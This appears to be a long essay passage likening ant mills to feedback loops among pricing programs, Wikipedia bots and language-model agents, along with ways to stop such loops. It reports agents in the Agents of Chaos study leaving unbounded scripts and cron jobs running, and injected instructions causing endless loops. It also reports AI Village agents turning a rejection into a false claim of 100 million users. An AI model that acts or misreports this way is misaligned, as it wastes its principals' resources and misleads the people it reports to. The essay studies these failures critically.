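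Deaths cannot explain the early drop. In the laboratory, Zanola and colleagues fed poisoned sugar to 120 ants, and only seven died within six hours. Another 120 ants drank plain sugar, and all survived. If anything, the death rate should have been lower in the field, where ants could share the poison with nestmates.

But the test recorded only whether the ants were alive, not whether they could still forage. Traffic could collapse without any ant avoiding the place if ants fell ill after drinking and stayed in the nest. Fewer would then walk back over the bridge and renew its scent, and a trail that fades as fast as a Pharaoh's ant trail would soon stop attracting newcomers.

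Illness is a less likely explanation for a detour on the trunk trail. In several trials, ants formed a new path that left the trail before the poisoned bridge and rejoined it a couple of meters beyond. Illness might keep ants at home, but it would not lead the healthy ones around a particular spot. Zanola and colleagues also cite carpenter ants that bent their trail into a semicircle about 30 centimeters from a poisoned bait.

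How the ants connect the harm with the place is unknown. Zanola and colleagues think ants that feel ill probably learn to avoid the food or the area where they last fed. They doubt that the ants were reacting to dead nestmates at the bait, because boric acid kills too slowly. They also suspect that communication spreads the avoidance to ants that never drank the poison, perhaps through a chemical mark that repels nestmates or a change in the mix of trail scents. They tested none of these possibilities.

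Leafcutter ants have a similar delayed response. They grow a fungus for food, and if leaves containing a fungicide harm it, the ants stop collecting that kind of leaf. In laboratory colonies, the rejection begins about six hours after the leaves reach the fungus and can last for weeks, even when later leaves are harmless.

### Which of these responses could work in a ring

Leafcutters and Argentine ants learn that a trail is bad from the harm caused by what they bring home. Ants in a mill have no food that could make them ill and no nest where the damage could show. Exhaustion might warn them instead, and a mill that lasts a day would give them plenty of time to respond, since Argentine ants take about three hours. But the Argentine ants could avoid one short stretch and still use the rest of the trunk trail. In a ring, every stretch is equally bad, and the ants have no other marked path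 to follow.

Fire ants' habit of marking less as food runs out would not help either, since army ants lay scent before they have found anything.

Pharaoh's ants leave a repellent "no entry" scent on branches that lead to no food, which turns other foragers back at the fork. This works only if an ant can tell that a branch has failed and there is another branch to take. A ring has no dead end to show an ant that the search has failed, and no fork where the scent could redirect others.

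If ants released a repellent after walking for a certain time without finding food, it could still break up a ring, because it would work without a fork or a nest. The delay would have to be long, though, because army ants on ordinary raids walk a long way before they reach prey, and a short delay would also turn them back from good routes.

Crowding is different because ants can sense it anywhere. If army ants in a mill marked the trail less when they met nestmates, as black garden ants do, it would weaken but not disappear.

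The trail equation, in which the strength settles at qd/k, shows why. Let the scent each ant leaves, d, shrink as the traffic, q, grows, so that

d = 1 / (1 + q/10)

If a tenth of the scent disappears each minute, the trail has these strengths:

| Ants per minute | Constant marking | Less marking when crowded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 91 |

The weaker trail makes it easier for a stray to draw others away from a crowded ring. Under the earlier rule for a fork, when 100 ants pass each minute, a fresh mark of one unit would attract about one ant in 8,300, compared with one in a million if ants marked at a constant rate. But the remaining ants mark more heavily as traffic falls, which helps preserve the ring as it shrinks. If traffic drops from 100 ants a minute to 10, the trail keeps more than half its strength, whereas with constant marking it would keep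 a tenth.

The effect might also be small in a mature mill. If ants mark less mainly after meeting nestmates head-on, few would mark less once they are all walking the same way.

Of these responses, the crazy ants' randomness is the best candidate for breaking up a mill. It does not depend on food, a nest or any sign that the path has failed, so it would work as well in a ring as anywhere else. An ant that sometimes ignored the trail would eventually walk out of the mill, and others might follow it, as ants followed the stray that ended Beebe's column.

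But an army ant that leaves the ring still has to come across her colony or one of its trails. If only one in ten got back, a mutation that freed all 500 ants from a mill would save the colony 50 workers. Selection for leaving would then be even weaker than the size and rarity of mills suggest.

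## Pricing programs and Wikipedia bots that reacted to each other

Ants that occasionally stray can break up a ring, but a program that applies the same rule every day never strays. In early 2011, two booksellers' programs on Amazon kept resetting their prices in response to each other until one copy of a biology book was listed at over $23 million. On Wikipedia, editing programs undid one another's changes hundreds of thousands of times. In both cases, the programs responded to public traces. The booksellers' programs read posted prices and added their own, and the Wikipedia programs read the text of pages and changed it.

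### A book about flies for $23 million

The book was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 work on developmental biology. Eisen (2011) reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that when a researcher in his laboratory tried to buy a copy, Amazon listed 15 used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The other new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

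Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the rule behind each price. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin, like a shop that charges $9.98 because its rival charges $10.00. Bordeebook's reason for always charging more is less clear. It had far more good customer ratings than most sellers, and some buyers might pay extra for that. Eisen thought it more likely that bordeebook had no copy. It could list the book anyway and, if someone ordered it, buy profnath's copy and send it on. The 27 percent markup would cover the cost of reselling it.

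Either rule works against a seller whose price stays put. If a rival charges a fixed $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83 and bordeebook's gives $127.06, and neither price moves again. But when each seller's price depends on the other's, the two multipliers combine:

P(n) = P(0) × (0.9983 × 1.270589)^n = P(0) × 1.2684^n

Here P(0) is bordeebook's starting price and P(n) is its price after n rounds. In each round, each seller resets its price once. The price rises by nearly 27 percent a round, so it doubles about every three rounds and grows almost elevenfold in ten.

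The recorded prices fit this formula closely. Ten rounds of repricing from the $2,198,177.95 that Gawker reports give a price within $50 of the book's peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18.

Nobody recorded the price at which the climb began. Reaching the peak would take 51 rounds from $134.97, bordeebook's price after the sellers came back down, or 56 rounds from $35.54, the price of the cheapest used copy. At one round a day, the loop would have started in late February. The starting price has little effect on this estimate, because even a price ten times higher would shorten the climb by fewer than ten rounds.

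If Eisen is right about bordeebook, only one new copy was for sale, and profnath's program was undercutting a marked-up offer to resell profnath's own copy. Similarly, the head of Beebe's column may have run into the start of its own trail.

### How the climb ended

On April 19, profnath's price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, again 1.270589 times profnath's price. Eisen wrote in his post only that somebody noticed. UPI (2011) reports his guess that an Amazon worker corrected the prices by hand.

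Bordeebook's rule was evidently still running after the correction. If profnath had gone back to its old rule, the price could have returned to its peak in 51 days.

A week later, AskWoody found only one new copy on Amazon, listed by bordeebook at $976.98. The two earlier pricing rules cannot explain that price. Starting from $134.97, they would give $904 after eight rounds and $1,147 after nine, and only seven days had passed.

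Eisen doubted that his laboratory had found the only case of this kind. The Late Age of Print mentions a reader who pointed him to another secondhand book on Amazon, priced at $900 million. The fly book's price would have reached that level in only about 15 more rounds if it had kept growing at the same rate past its peak, but the $900 million price alone does not show that a similar loop produced it.

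### Why the price grew and a ring's scent levels off

In the trail equation, scent levels off because each ant adds a fixed amount while decay removes a fixed share. The booksellers' programs raised the price each round by an amount proportional to the price, and no decay offset the increases. A trail would grow in the same way only if ants left more scent the more they found, and added it faster than it decayed.

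The booksellers' prices would have stayed steady if bordeebook had charged 0.17 percent more than profnath instead of 27 percent more, because that markup would have canceled profnath's discount. Any larger markup makes the prices rise. If both sellers had used profnath's multiplier, the prices would have fallen by half in about 204 rounds.

Eisen blamed the runaway price on the lack of a "sanity check" in the programs. If bordeebook's program had refused to charge more than $500, its price would have risen from $134.97 to that limit in the sixth round and stayed there, with profnath's at $499.15. Each price would still have depended mainly on the other, and the book would still have been absurdly expensive, but probably nobody would have written about it. A steady loop is harder to notice than one whose numbers keep growing, so it can run for years, as one between two programs on Wikipedia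 did.

### Bots that undid one another's edits

Programs called bots do much of the routine work on Wikipedia, such as fixing links and removing vandalism. In 2014 they made about 15 percent of all edits. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues examined how often bots undid one another's work. They analyzed the edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to about 2010 and identified 1,549 bots.

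Their measure was the revert, an edit that restores an earlier version of a page. A computer can find reverts in any language by looking for identical versions. (This would miss many loops among language-model agents, which can repeat themselves in different words.)

Over the ten years, bots on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times each on average, while human editors reverted one another 3 times each. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese one. Reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart and were split more evenly between the two sides than reverts between people. Tsvetkova and colleagues described these exchanges as sterile "fights" that could last for years, and the University of Oxford's *Computer bots are like humans, having fights lasting years* repeated that description for the press.

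Tsvetkova and colleagues explain that the 105 and the 3 are not a fair comparison, because bots edit far more than people do and reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits. The difference between the Portuguese and German bots also disappears after adjusting for their activity. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions. The researchers thought it had probably ended in 2013, when a central database called Wikidata began to handle those links.

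The two booksellers were competitors, but Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers on the bot study, said in an interview with the Oxford Internet Institute that the reverts were surprising because the bots all had the same goal and were not competing.

### What the bots were changing

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) looked at what the reverts did. Geiger and Halfaker had both edited Wikipedia for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it. They knew the bots' tasks well, but they may also have been inclined to defend the bots. They published their data and code so that others could check the results.

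One of the supposed fights was between Xqbot and DarknessBot, which both fixed double redirects. A redirect is a page that sends readers from one version of a title to another. If an editor then renames the article, the old redirect leads to a second redirect, which leads to the article. A bot repairs this by pointing the old redirect straight at the article.

In February 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. Within five hours, Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, citing Wikipedia's style guide, and DarknessBot updated the same redirect. This restored the text from before Xqbot's edit, so it counts as one bot reverting another.

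Both edits were correct when the bots made them. The bots ran the same code, so either one could have made both edits, in which case the data would have shown no dispute between bots.

Xqbot and DarknessBot averaged only slightly more than one revert per article, though news coverage made them look far more hostile. According to a report reposted by Columbia Engineering, they fought over 3,629 articles, with more than 2,000 reverts by Xqbot and more than 1,700 by DarknessBot. If the bots had been repeatedly fighting over particular pages, there should have been many more reverts per article.

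This also helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree about how often bots reverted each other in return. Tsvetkova and colleagues added up each pair's reverts across all articles, so two bots that cleaned up after each other on different pages would seem to be reverting each other in return. Geiger and Halfaker counted each article separately. In seven language editions up to the end of 2016, they found 561,936 reverts of bots by bots on articles, and in 93.9 percent of cases the reverted bot did not revert the other bot on that article. Half of the reverts undid an edit more than 62 days old.

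### How much of it was conflict

Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts using edit summaries, the short notes in which bots describe their changes. Redirects and links between language editions accounted for 95.8 percent of them. Geiger and Halfaker concluded that at most 4 percent of the reverts were conflicts, and that the true share was probably about 0.5 percent, or some 3,000 reverts.

A bot's edit summary can misdescribe the edit, because the developer writes it in advance. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references while still labeling the edits as "rescuing" them. Geiger and Halfaker therefore also checked samples of the actual changes, including 1 percent of the reverts in each of the largest categories.

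Their estimate covers a later period than the first study. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on the English Wikipedia in 20 days. It had the approval of Wikipedia's editors to remove links that Wikidata had made unnecessary. Cleanups like this reduce conflict's share of the total, so the share before 2011 could have been higher than 0.5 percent. But the first study found that most of the reverting bots worked on links between languages, so routine maintenance probably explains most of the earlier reverts too.

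In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane examined four bots' edits from the first three weeks of January 2019 and found no conflict between bots. Their samples were small, and they counted only reverts made within 24 hours, so they would have missed a slow dispute.

They did find that a high revert count was a good reason to look more closely at a bot, even though it did not reveal what was wrong. Human editors had reverted RonBot 429 times, and 90 percent of a sample of 20 reverts appeared to result from a malfunction. The bot had been listing football players as having no declared position when their articles already gave one.

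Researchers still use reverts as a sign of conflict. Yasseri (2024) calls them a straightforward way to identify negative interactions between editors in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, and says that bots can contribute to persistent conflicts with one another. Reverts are a better guide to disputes between people than between bots, because a person who undoes an edit often objects to it, while a bot may undo one only because the page it links to has moved.

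### Loops that did useful work and loops that did not

Some bots did get stuck undoing each other's edits. Mathbot updated lists of mathematical topics every day and wrote links in a form that gave the page's name twice. FrescoBot, which ran every month or two, shortened them. The next day, Mathbot put the longer form back. The loop ran from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts, until someone told Mathbot's developer, who fixed it. Both forms look the same to a reader, which may be why the loop lasted two and a half years. The booksellers' loop probably lasted less than two months.

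RussBot and Cydebot undid each other's edits because they were following different instructions. In August 2009, Wikipedia's editors decided to use a longer name for a category of Super Nintendo games. An administrator set Cydebot to move the articles, but forgot to remove an old redirect that made RussBot use the shorter name. RussBot moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer noticed and removed the redirect.

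Other bots are supposed to keep undoing each other's work. When an administrator locks a page against editing, one bot adds a notice, and when the lock expires, another bot removes it. If administrators lock the page often, its edit history looks like a long fight between the bots, although each edit is correct.

These cases can be told apart by what triggers each revert, but not by the number of reverts. The bots that maintain the notices respond to an administrator's decision, and the redirect bots to a new title. Their loops resemble a fire ant trail that lasts only while ants keep finding food. Mathbot and FrescoBot needed no new event, because each bot's edit gave the other something to change.

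Even in a genuine fight, one of the bots may be doing useful work. When CyberBot II damaged references in 2016, another bot, AnomieBOT, kept repairing them. The two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times on one page in four days. Turning off either bot would have stopped the fight, but without AnomieBOT the references would have stayed broken. After several editors complained, CyberBot II's developer turned it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

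## Language-model agents that could not end a conversation

Mathbot and FrescoBot undid each other's edits for two and a half years because their code allowed no other response. A language-model agent composes each message anew, so it could write a goodbye and then stop. But the agents at HurumoAI, a technology company that the journalist Evan Ratliff set up in the summer of 2025, apparently kept writing until their credit ran out.

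Ratliff started the company for his podcast, *Shell Game*. He told Scientific American that he was the only human in the company and that all the other founders and employees were AI agents. Each agent stayed idle until a message triggered it. At first Ratliff sent the messages. Then he let the agents trigger one another and soon found it harder to stop them than to get them to work, according to Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues*.

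One day Ratliff asked the group on Slack, a workplace chat service, how everyone's weekend had been. An agent named Tyler described a Saturday hike at Point Reyes, and several others described hikes of their own, all of them invented. Ratliff joked that this sounded like the start of a company outing. Over the next two hours, the agents posted about 150 messages planning one.

Accounts differ on how the agents stopped. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports that Ratliff had logged off and the agents stopped only when they had used up the $30 he had paid in advance. R&D World reports that he shut them down after the $30 was gone. Ratliff said on the podcast that the agents "talked themselves to death", which fits the first account better.

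Thirty dollars for 150 messages is 20 cents a message. Providers charge for models by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* lists a price of $15 per million tokens of output for one of Anthropic's models. At that price, 20 cents buys about 13,000 tokens of writing, far more than a chat message contains. Most of the money probably went on reading, because an agent has to read the conversation so far before adding to it.

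### Six agents on two chat servers

Ratliff's agents fell into their loop by accident, but Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to cause one on purpose in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine, with 20 gigabytes of storage, files that served as its memory, and access to email and the chat service Discord. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

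The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that gives an agent two ways to act without receiving a message. A "heartbeat" prompts it every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, and a "cron job" runs a task at a set time. Both often failed during the study, and people started most of what the agents did.

The looping experiment grew out of a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more. The researchers then tried four times to produce a real loop.

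In the first, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recently updated file, kept checking for about three minutes, waiting longer each time, and then stopped.

The second attempt removed that stopping point. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor the same file for changes. Every check would alter the file, much as each ant in a mill renews the trail it is following. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, instead of running the loop itself, and reported that the setup was complete. Neither script had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill, but left its two scripts running.

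In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux's own messages appeared in the chat tagged with its user ID, and it treated them as messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. Ash described the mistake correctly but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

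Only the fourth attempt produced a lasting exchange. A researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a cron job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. *Agents of Chaos* gives conflicting accounts of the outcome, though neither agent ended the exchange in either one. One passage describes the exchange as still going on at the time of writing, and another describes the owner intervening after more than a week.

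This is weak evidence that agents drift into endless conversations by themselves, because their instructions required them to answer every message with a question, and two people following the same instructions would never finish either. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. The scripts and the cron job may be more worrying, because the agents set them up without being told to run them forever.

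The exchange was also cheap. If the 60,000 tokens include everything the agents read and wrote, they would cost at most 90 cents at $15 per million tokens. HurumoAI's agents spent more than 30 times as much in two hours, so a loop that lasts longer doesn't necessarily cost more.

### Why one reply leads to another

An agent program typically calls its language model when a message arrives and sends out whatever the model writes. A person who receives that message can ignore it, but another agent of this kind replies automatically, which triggers the first agent again.

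Saying goodbye does not break this cycle, because a goodbye is another message. In another case from the same study, one of six researchers whom Ash had named in a public post complained of a privacy violation. In the argument that followed, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding but kept answering whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues explain that Ash had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing.

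When an OpenClaw agent finds nothing that needs attention during a heartbeat, it returns a fixed phrase, which the software discards without sending anything. The same option for chat messages would let a conversation end, provided the model used it. If two agents each had a 5 percent chance of leaving any message unanswered, their conversations would last 20 messages on average, and only about one in 2,000 would reach 150.

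A group conversation is harder to end than one between two agents, because each message can draw several replies. If four agents read every message and each answers half of the time, a message draws two replies on average, and the conversation grows. It would die out only if each agent ignored more than three-quarters of the messages it read. Nobody at HurumoAI had the job of ending the discussion. Ratliff had made an agent named Kyle the chief executive, but only in Kyle's written instructions, and the software gave Kyle no control over the others.

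The transcript, the running record of messages that an agent reads before writing the next one, also creates positive feedback. A language model continues a text in a way that fits what is already there. After 100 messages about a company outing, almost everything the model reads is about the outing, which makes another message about it more likely. Shapira and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2022), who studied models that fall into self-reinforcing repetition and have trouble escaping it. Newer models have largely overcome the simple form of this problem, but models that reason at length before answering can still loop. Pipis and colleagues (2025) attribute some of that looping to models avoiding correct but harder steps.

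A longer transcript also raises the price of each message. If each of N messages contains m tokens, and one agent reads the whole transcript before writing each message, the agents read roughly

m × N² / 2

tokens in total. For 150 messages of 100 tokens each, they write 15,000 tokens and read about 1.1 million. Doubling the length of the conversation doubles the writing but quadruples the reading, unless the software shortens the transcript or the provider charges less for text that the model has already processed.

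The exchange between Ash and Flux resembles ants following a neighbor more than ants following a trail. An ant leading a tandem run keeps going as long as something taps her, even a hair, and each agent kept going as long as messages arrived. If one had gone silent, the other would have had nothing to answer. Unlike an abandoned scent trail, which can still lead a passing ant, a transcript left on a server prompts no agent to reply. Flux's cron job makes this difference less clear, because it would have kept checking the channel even without a new message.

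The transcript is still a trace, and it probably keeps the agents on one subject. An experimenter could test this by letting two agents talk while showing each only its instructions and the latest message. If they kept replying but wandered from subject to subject, that would mean the latest message is enough to sustain the exchange, but the earlier transcript is needed to keep it on one subject. Unlike pheromone, which evaporates, old messages keep their full wording until the software cuts or compresses the transcript to fit the amount of text the model can read at once.

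### Claude in conversation with Claude

Two agents can converge on a theme even when nobody gives them one. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's tests and behavior, for Claude Opus 4. It describes a pattern that appeared when copies of Claude talked to each other, which the company named the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points.

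The interviewer in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* describes a kind of feedback loop that ends in something like Buddhism or Eastern mysticism. He opens the interview by reading a sample: "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn". Sam Bowman of Anthropic says that he and a colleague had seen transcripts like this on the internet before they found the behavior in their own experiments.

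The pattern also appeared in automated tests that gave the models specific tasks or roles, including harmful ones, so it may not be fully explained by open-ended chats leaving a model little to discuss except itself. The models reached the blissful state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of those tests, according to the passage of the system card that Nautilus reprints. Anthropic had not seen any other state like it.

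Later models have other favorite subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests that Anthropic reported with its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes 200 conversations for each of seven models. The experimenters connected two copies of a model for 30 turns and told them, in varying words, that they could act freely. These were the most common topics for four of the models:

| Model | Most common topic | Approximate share |
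|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Opus 4.6 | Performativity | 46% |

If these figures are shares of conversations, about 144 of Sonnet 4's 200 were mainly about consciousness, and about 92 of Opus 4.6's dealt with performativity, roughly whether the models were putting on a performance. The subject varied by model though the setup was the same, so the theme seems to come from the model's training, while the back-and-forth lets it develop.

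Copies of one Claude model tend to end up on the same subject in separate conversations, which suggests that each reply leans slightly in one direction. This differs from ants choosing between two equally good branches of a trail, where chance decides which branch the colony settles on and repeated trials should split between the two.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to repeatedly asking an image generator to copy a picture, which usually ends in the same kind of grotesque caricature. A bias too small to notice in one copy can become obvious after many. If each message in a conversation contained 10 percent more spiritual language than the last, the thirtieth would contain about 16 times as much as the first. A human partner would usually interrupt the trend by asking about something else. A second instance of the model has the same bias, so it continues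 the trend, and the increases compound as the two booksellers' markups did.

The topic counts are weaker evidence of drift than they look, because they give the main subject of a conversation without showing whether it started there. Comparing the first five turns with the last five would show how much the topic had changed. The tests also do not show whether the copies would ever have stopped, because the experimenters ended every conversation after 30 turns.

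### How often agents repeat steps or miss the end

Most groups of agents work on tasks, and the main source of figures on how they fail is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025). The researchers annotated records of more than 1,600 runs on seven frameworks, which are software kits for building groups of agents, and sorted the failures into 14 types, a classification known as MAST. The frameworks include AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

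Two of its types concern loops. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) defines the first, "step repetition", as an agent needlessly redoing completed steps without any new information. It defines the second as an agent failing to recognize that the conditions for stopping have been met, and so continuing.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports rates of 15.7 percent for step repetition and 12.4 percent for missed stopping conditions. It presents these as measurements of its own agents, but they may be MAST's. Its figure for misunderstandings between agents, 32.3 percent, is identical to the one that *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days* (Goryachev, 2026) takes from MAST. *Maat* (2026) omits the percentages for individual failure types because they changed between revisions of the MAST study.

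If the two figures are shares of all recorded failures, they add up to 28 percent of those failures. The share of runs that get stuck may differ, because one run can contain several failures and an agent that needlessly repeats a single step counts too. Goryachev reports that between 41 and 86.7 percent of runs failed, depending on the system, but multiplying these rates by 28 percent would not give the share of runs with a loop.

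*Think Locally, Explain Globally*, a newer comparison, suggests that repetition is often harmless. Step repetition was the most common failure for every model in the comparison, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But for Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71 percent of successful runs and 59 percent of failed ones. An agent investigating a problem may have good reason to check something twice.

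*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition, as MAST defines it, requires a shared process and does not occur when each agent keeps its own context. Ash and Flux kept separate contexts and still talked for nine days. They were producing new material instead of redoing finished steps, so their loop is consistent with the argument, but a count of repeated steps would have missed it. Their instructions contained no stopping condition, so they had not overlooked one either.

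### The $47,000 loop

Writers on AI agents often repeat a story about two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Goryachev calls it "a real documented incident", and freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Production-Safe Agent Loop* presents it as fact. *Your Agent Loops Forever* (2026) credits it to "someone on Reddit".

The story comes from a single account. Anhaia writes that it first appeared on Medium, a site where anyone can publish, and that the news site Tech Startups picked it up in November 2025. Goryachev attributes the account to Teja Kusireddy. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) traces it to GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product to prevent this kind of failure and advertised spending limits and loop limits among its features. ZenML warns that the account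 is also a sales pitch and says that basic monitoring should have caught the loop.

The weekly costs also do not add up to the total bill. The account gives API costs, the fees for using the models, of $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth. These total $25,658, leaving more than $21,000 of the bill unexplained. The difference could be a later charge or some other cost, but the retellings give both the weekly figures and the total without an explanation.

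A bill of that size is at least possible. Over eleven days, $47,000 is about $3 a minute. If the two agents sent six messages a minute between them, each message would cost about 50 cents. Anhaia lists two prices for the same Anthropic model. At the lower one, $3 per million input tokens, 50 cents would pay for reading about 165,000 tokens, or a book-length transcript, before each message.

Retellings have added details to the story. According to Anhaia, the Medium post mentions just four agents built with the LangChain framework, and their roles of research, analysis, verification and summary appear only in the Tech Startups version. Anhaia quotes one agent asking another to "please clarify section 3.2" but gives no source. In ZenML's version, the team finds and stops the loop in the fourth week, while in Anhaia's, the team learns of the problem from the monthly invoice.

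The story is therefore unverified. None of these retellings cites an invoice, a log or a second witness, so the number of them doesn't make the original claim more credible.

### Turn limits, budgets and checks on progress

Anhaia proposes stopping loops like this one by checking whether an agent repeats a tool request, which is an instruction to other software, such as a search or a message to another agent. A program reduces each request to a short code called a hash and stops the agent if the same code appears twice in a conversation.

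Anhaia claims that comparing hashes would have caught the $47,000 loop on its second round, because the agents were sending "effectively the same" request each time. But changing one character changes the hash, so requests with even slightly different wording would pass. HurumoAI's agents could plan an outing in 150 differently worded messages without triggering the check. It could also miss an exchange like that of Ash and Flux, who moved from a question about coordination to a protocol for it.

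A looser detector that compares meanings would catch more loops, but it would also stop more useful work. At the rates in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, a detector that ended every Gemini 3 Flash run containing a repeated step would stop 71% of the runs that were going to succeed and 59% of those that were going to fail. Anhaia allows three identical requests instead of two when an agent has a reason to repeat itself, such as checking whether a job has finished. That would reduce false alarms, though nobody has shown by how much.

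A turn limit ends a conversation even if no one recognizes that it is looping. After the outing conversation, Ratliff and his technical adviser gave each agent a fixed number of turns per meeting. The agents often used their turns to compliment one another, according to Science News, but the limit kept these exchanges from running on. If five agents had five turns each, a meeting would end after 25 messages instead of 150, and by the earlier formula the agents would read about one thirty-sixth as much.

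Anhaia's sample code allows an agent ten steps, but it resets the step count, the spending limit and the list of past requests every time the program runs. If each incoming Discord message started a new run, Ash and Flux could have exchanged messages forever without either reaching step ten. A limit on a conversation has to cover all the agents in it and carry over from one message to the next.

Budgets have the best evidence for stopping these conversations, though it comes from one episode. If Science News reported the ending correctly, HurumoAI's agents stopped when their $30 credit ran out, while nobody was watching and regardless of what they were discussing. A budget is less useful against a slow loop. If the 60,000 tokens are the full count, Ash and Flux's nine days of conversation would have cost less than the $1 per conversation that Anhaia's code allows, even without the resets.

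A limit should also be outside the model's control. Shapira and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which instructions hidden in an agent's input caused endless loops of actions in more than 80 percent of attempts. Such instructions might also make a model ignore a written rule to stop after ten messages, but an agent running on a prepaid account that it cannot top up would still stop when the money ran out.

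None of these limits distinguishes a useful conversation from an empty one, so someone outside the exchange has to judge whether it is making progress. A Google DeepMind study, not yet peer-reviewed when Science News reported it, found that teams of agents worked better when one agent delegated tasks and managed the rest. James Zou of Stanford University adds a critic agent that looks for mistakes in the others' work. His team of agents designed new proteins, two of which showed promise in simple laboratory tests. Neither project tested whether a manager or a critic ends conversations that have gone on too long.

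Noticing a problem is not enough if the observer has no duty to act. Ash correctly diagnosed Flux's confusion about its twin but let the confusion continue. A person with the power to stop an agent can also misjudge the situation, as Flux's owner did by taking Flux down because of a loop that a user was sustaining.

The easiest check depends on something outside the conversation. In the first experiment, Ash stopped after three minutes because its files had stopped changing. A conversation about a company outing has no such check unless somebody asks whether a venue has been booked. The relay between Ash and Flux would be even harder to judge because it produced a protocol that nobody had requested, so a check that looked only for new output would have let it continue.

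## Agents that share message boards and memory

An exchange between two agents ends when one of them stops replying. But if an agent leaves a note in a file, another agent can read it a month later and act on it, much as an ant can follow a trail after the ants that laid it have gone.

Outsiders have been able to watch agents do this in the AI Village for more than a year. There, AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do, gives agents built on different companies' models a common goal, a computer each, a group chat and memory files. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it started with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day.

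### Notes that agents later read as fact

A Village agent takes one action at a time, such as clicking a button or posting in the chat. After 40 actions, it decides what to add to its memory file. The software puts that file into the prompt at the start of the next session, along with recent chat messages and a limited history of what the agent did on its computer. If the file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a shorter version. A single Village goal can take three weeks, but AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) gives the file's limit as 7,500 characters, or roughly 1,200 words.

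Shortening notes tends to keep conclusions and drop the doubts attached to them. After several rewrites, a note can still record that an agent checked a document but not what it checked or what it was unsure about. The agent can compare the note with its action log during a session, but after enough rewrites it has only the note.

One error grew this way during a campaign to reduce global poverty. The agents built a website that checks which benefits a person qualifies for, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated, rejection. The agents treated the reply as "social proof" that their tool was useful, and wrote into memory that all future outreach should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people, "cutting manual screening time by 90%".

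An agent that read the note saw an endorsement, because it could no longer see the rejection behind it. Each time an agent repeated the claim, it left another message that later notes could draw on. Kozobarich doesn't trace the claim from one version to the next, so it may have grown in a few large jumps or in many small ones.

The agents may not have meant to deceive anyone. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the team had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and had never caught one stating in its reasoning that it would lie and then lying. The models still made many false claims that happened to suit them.

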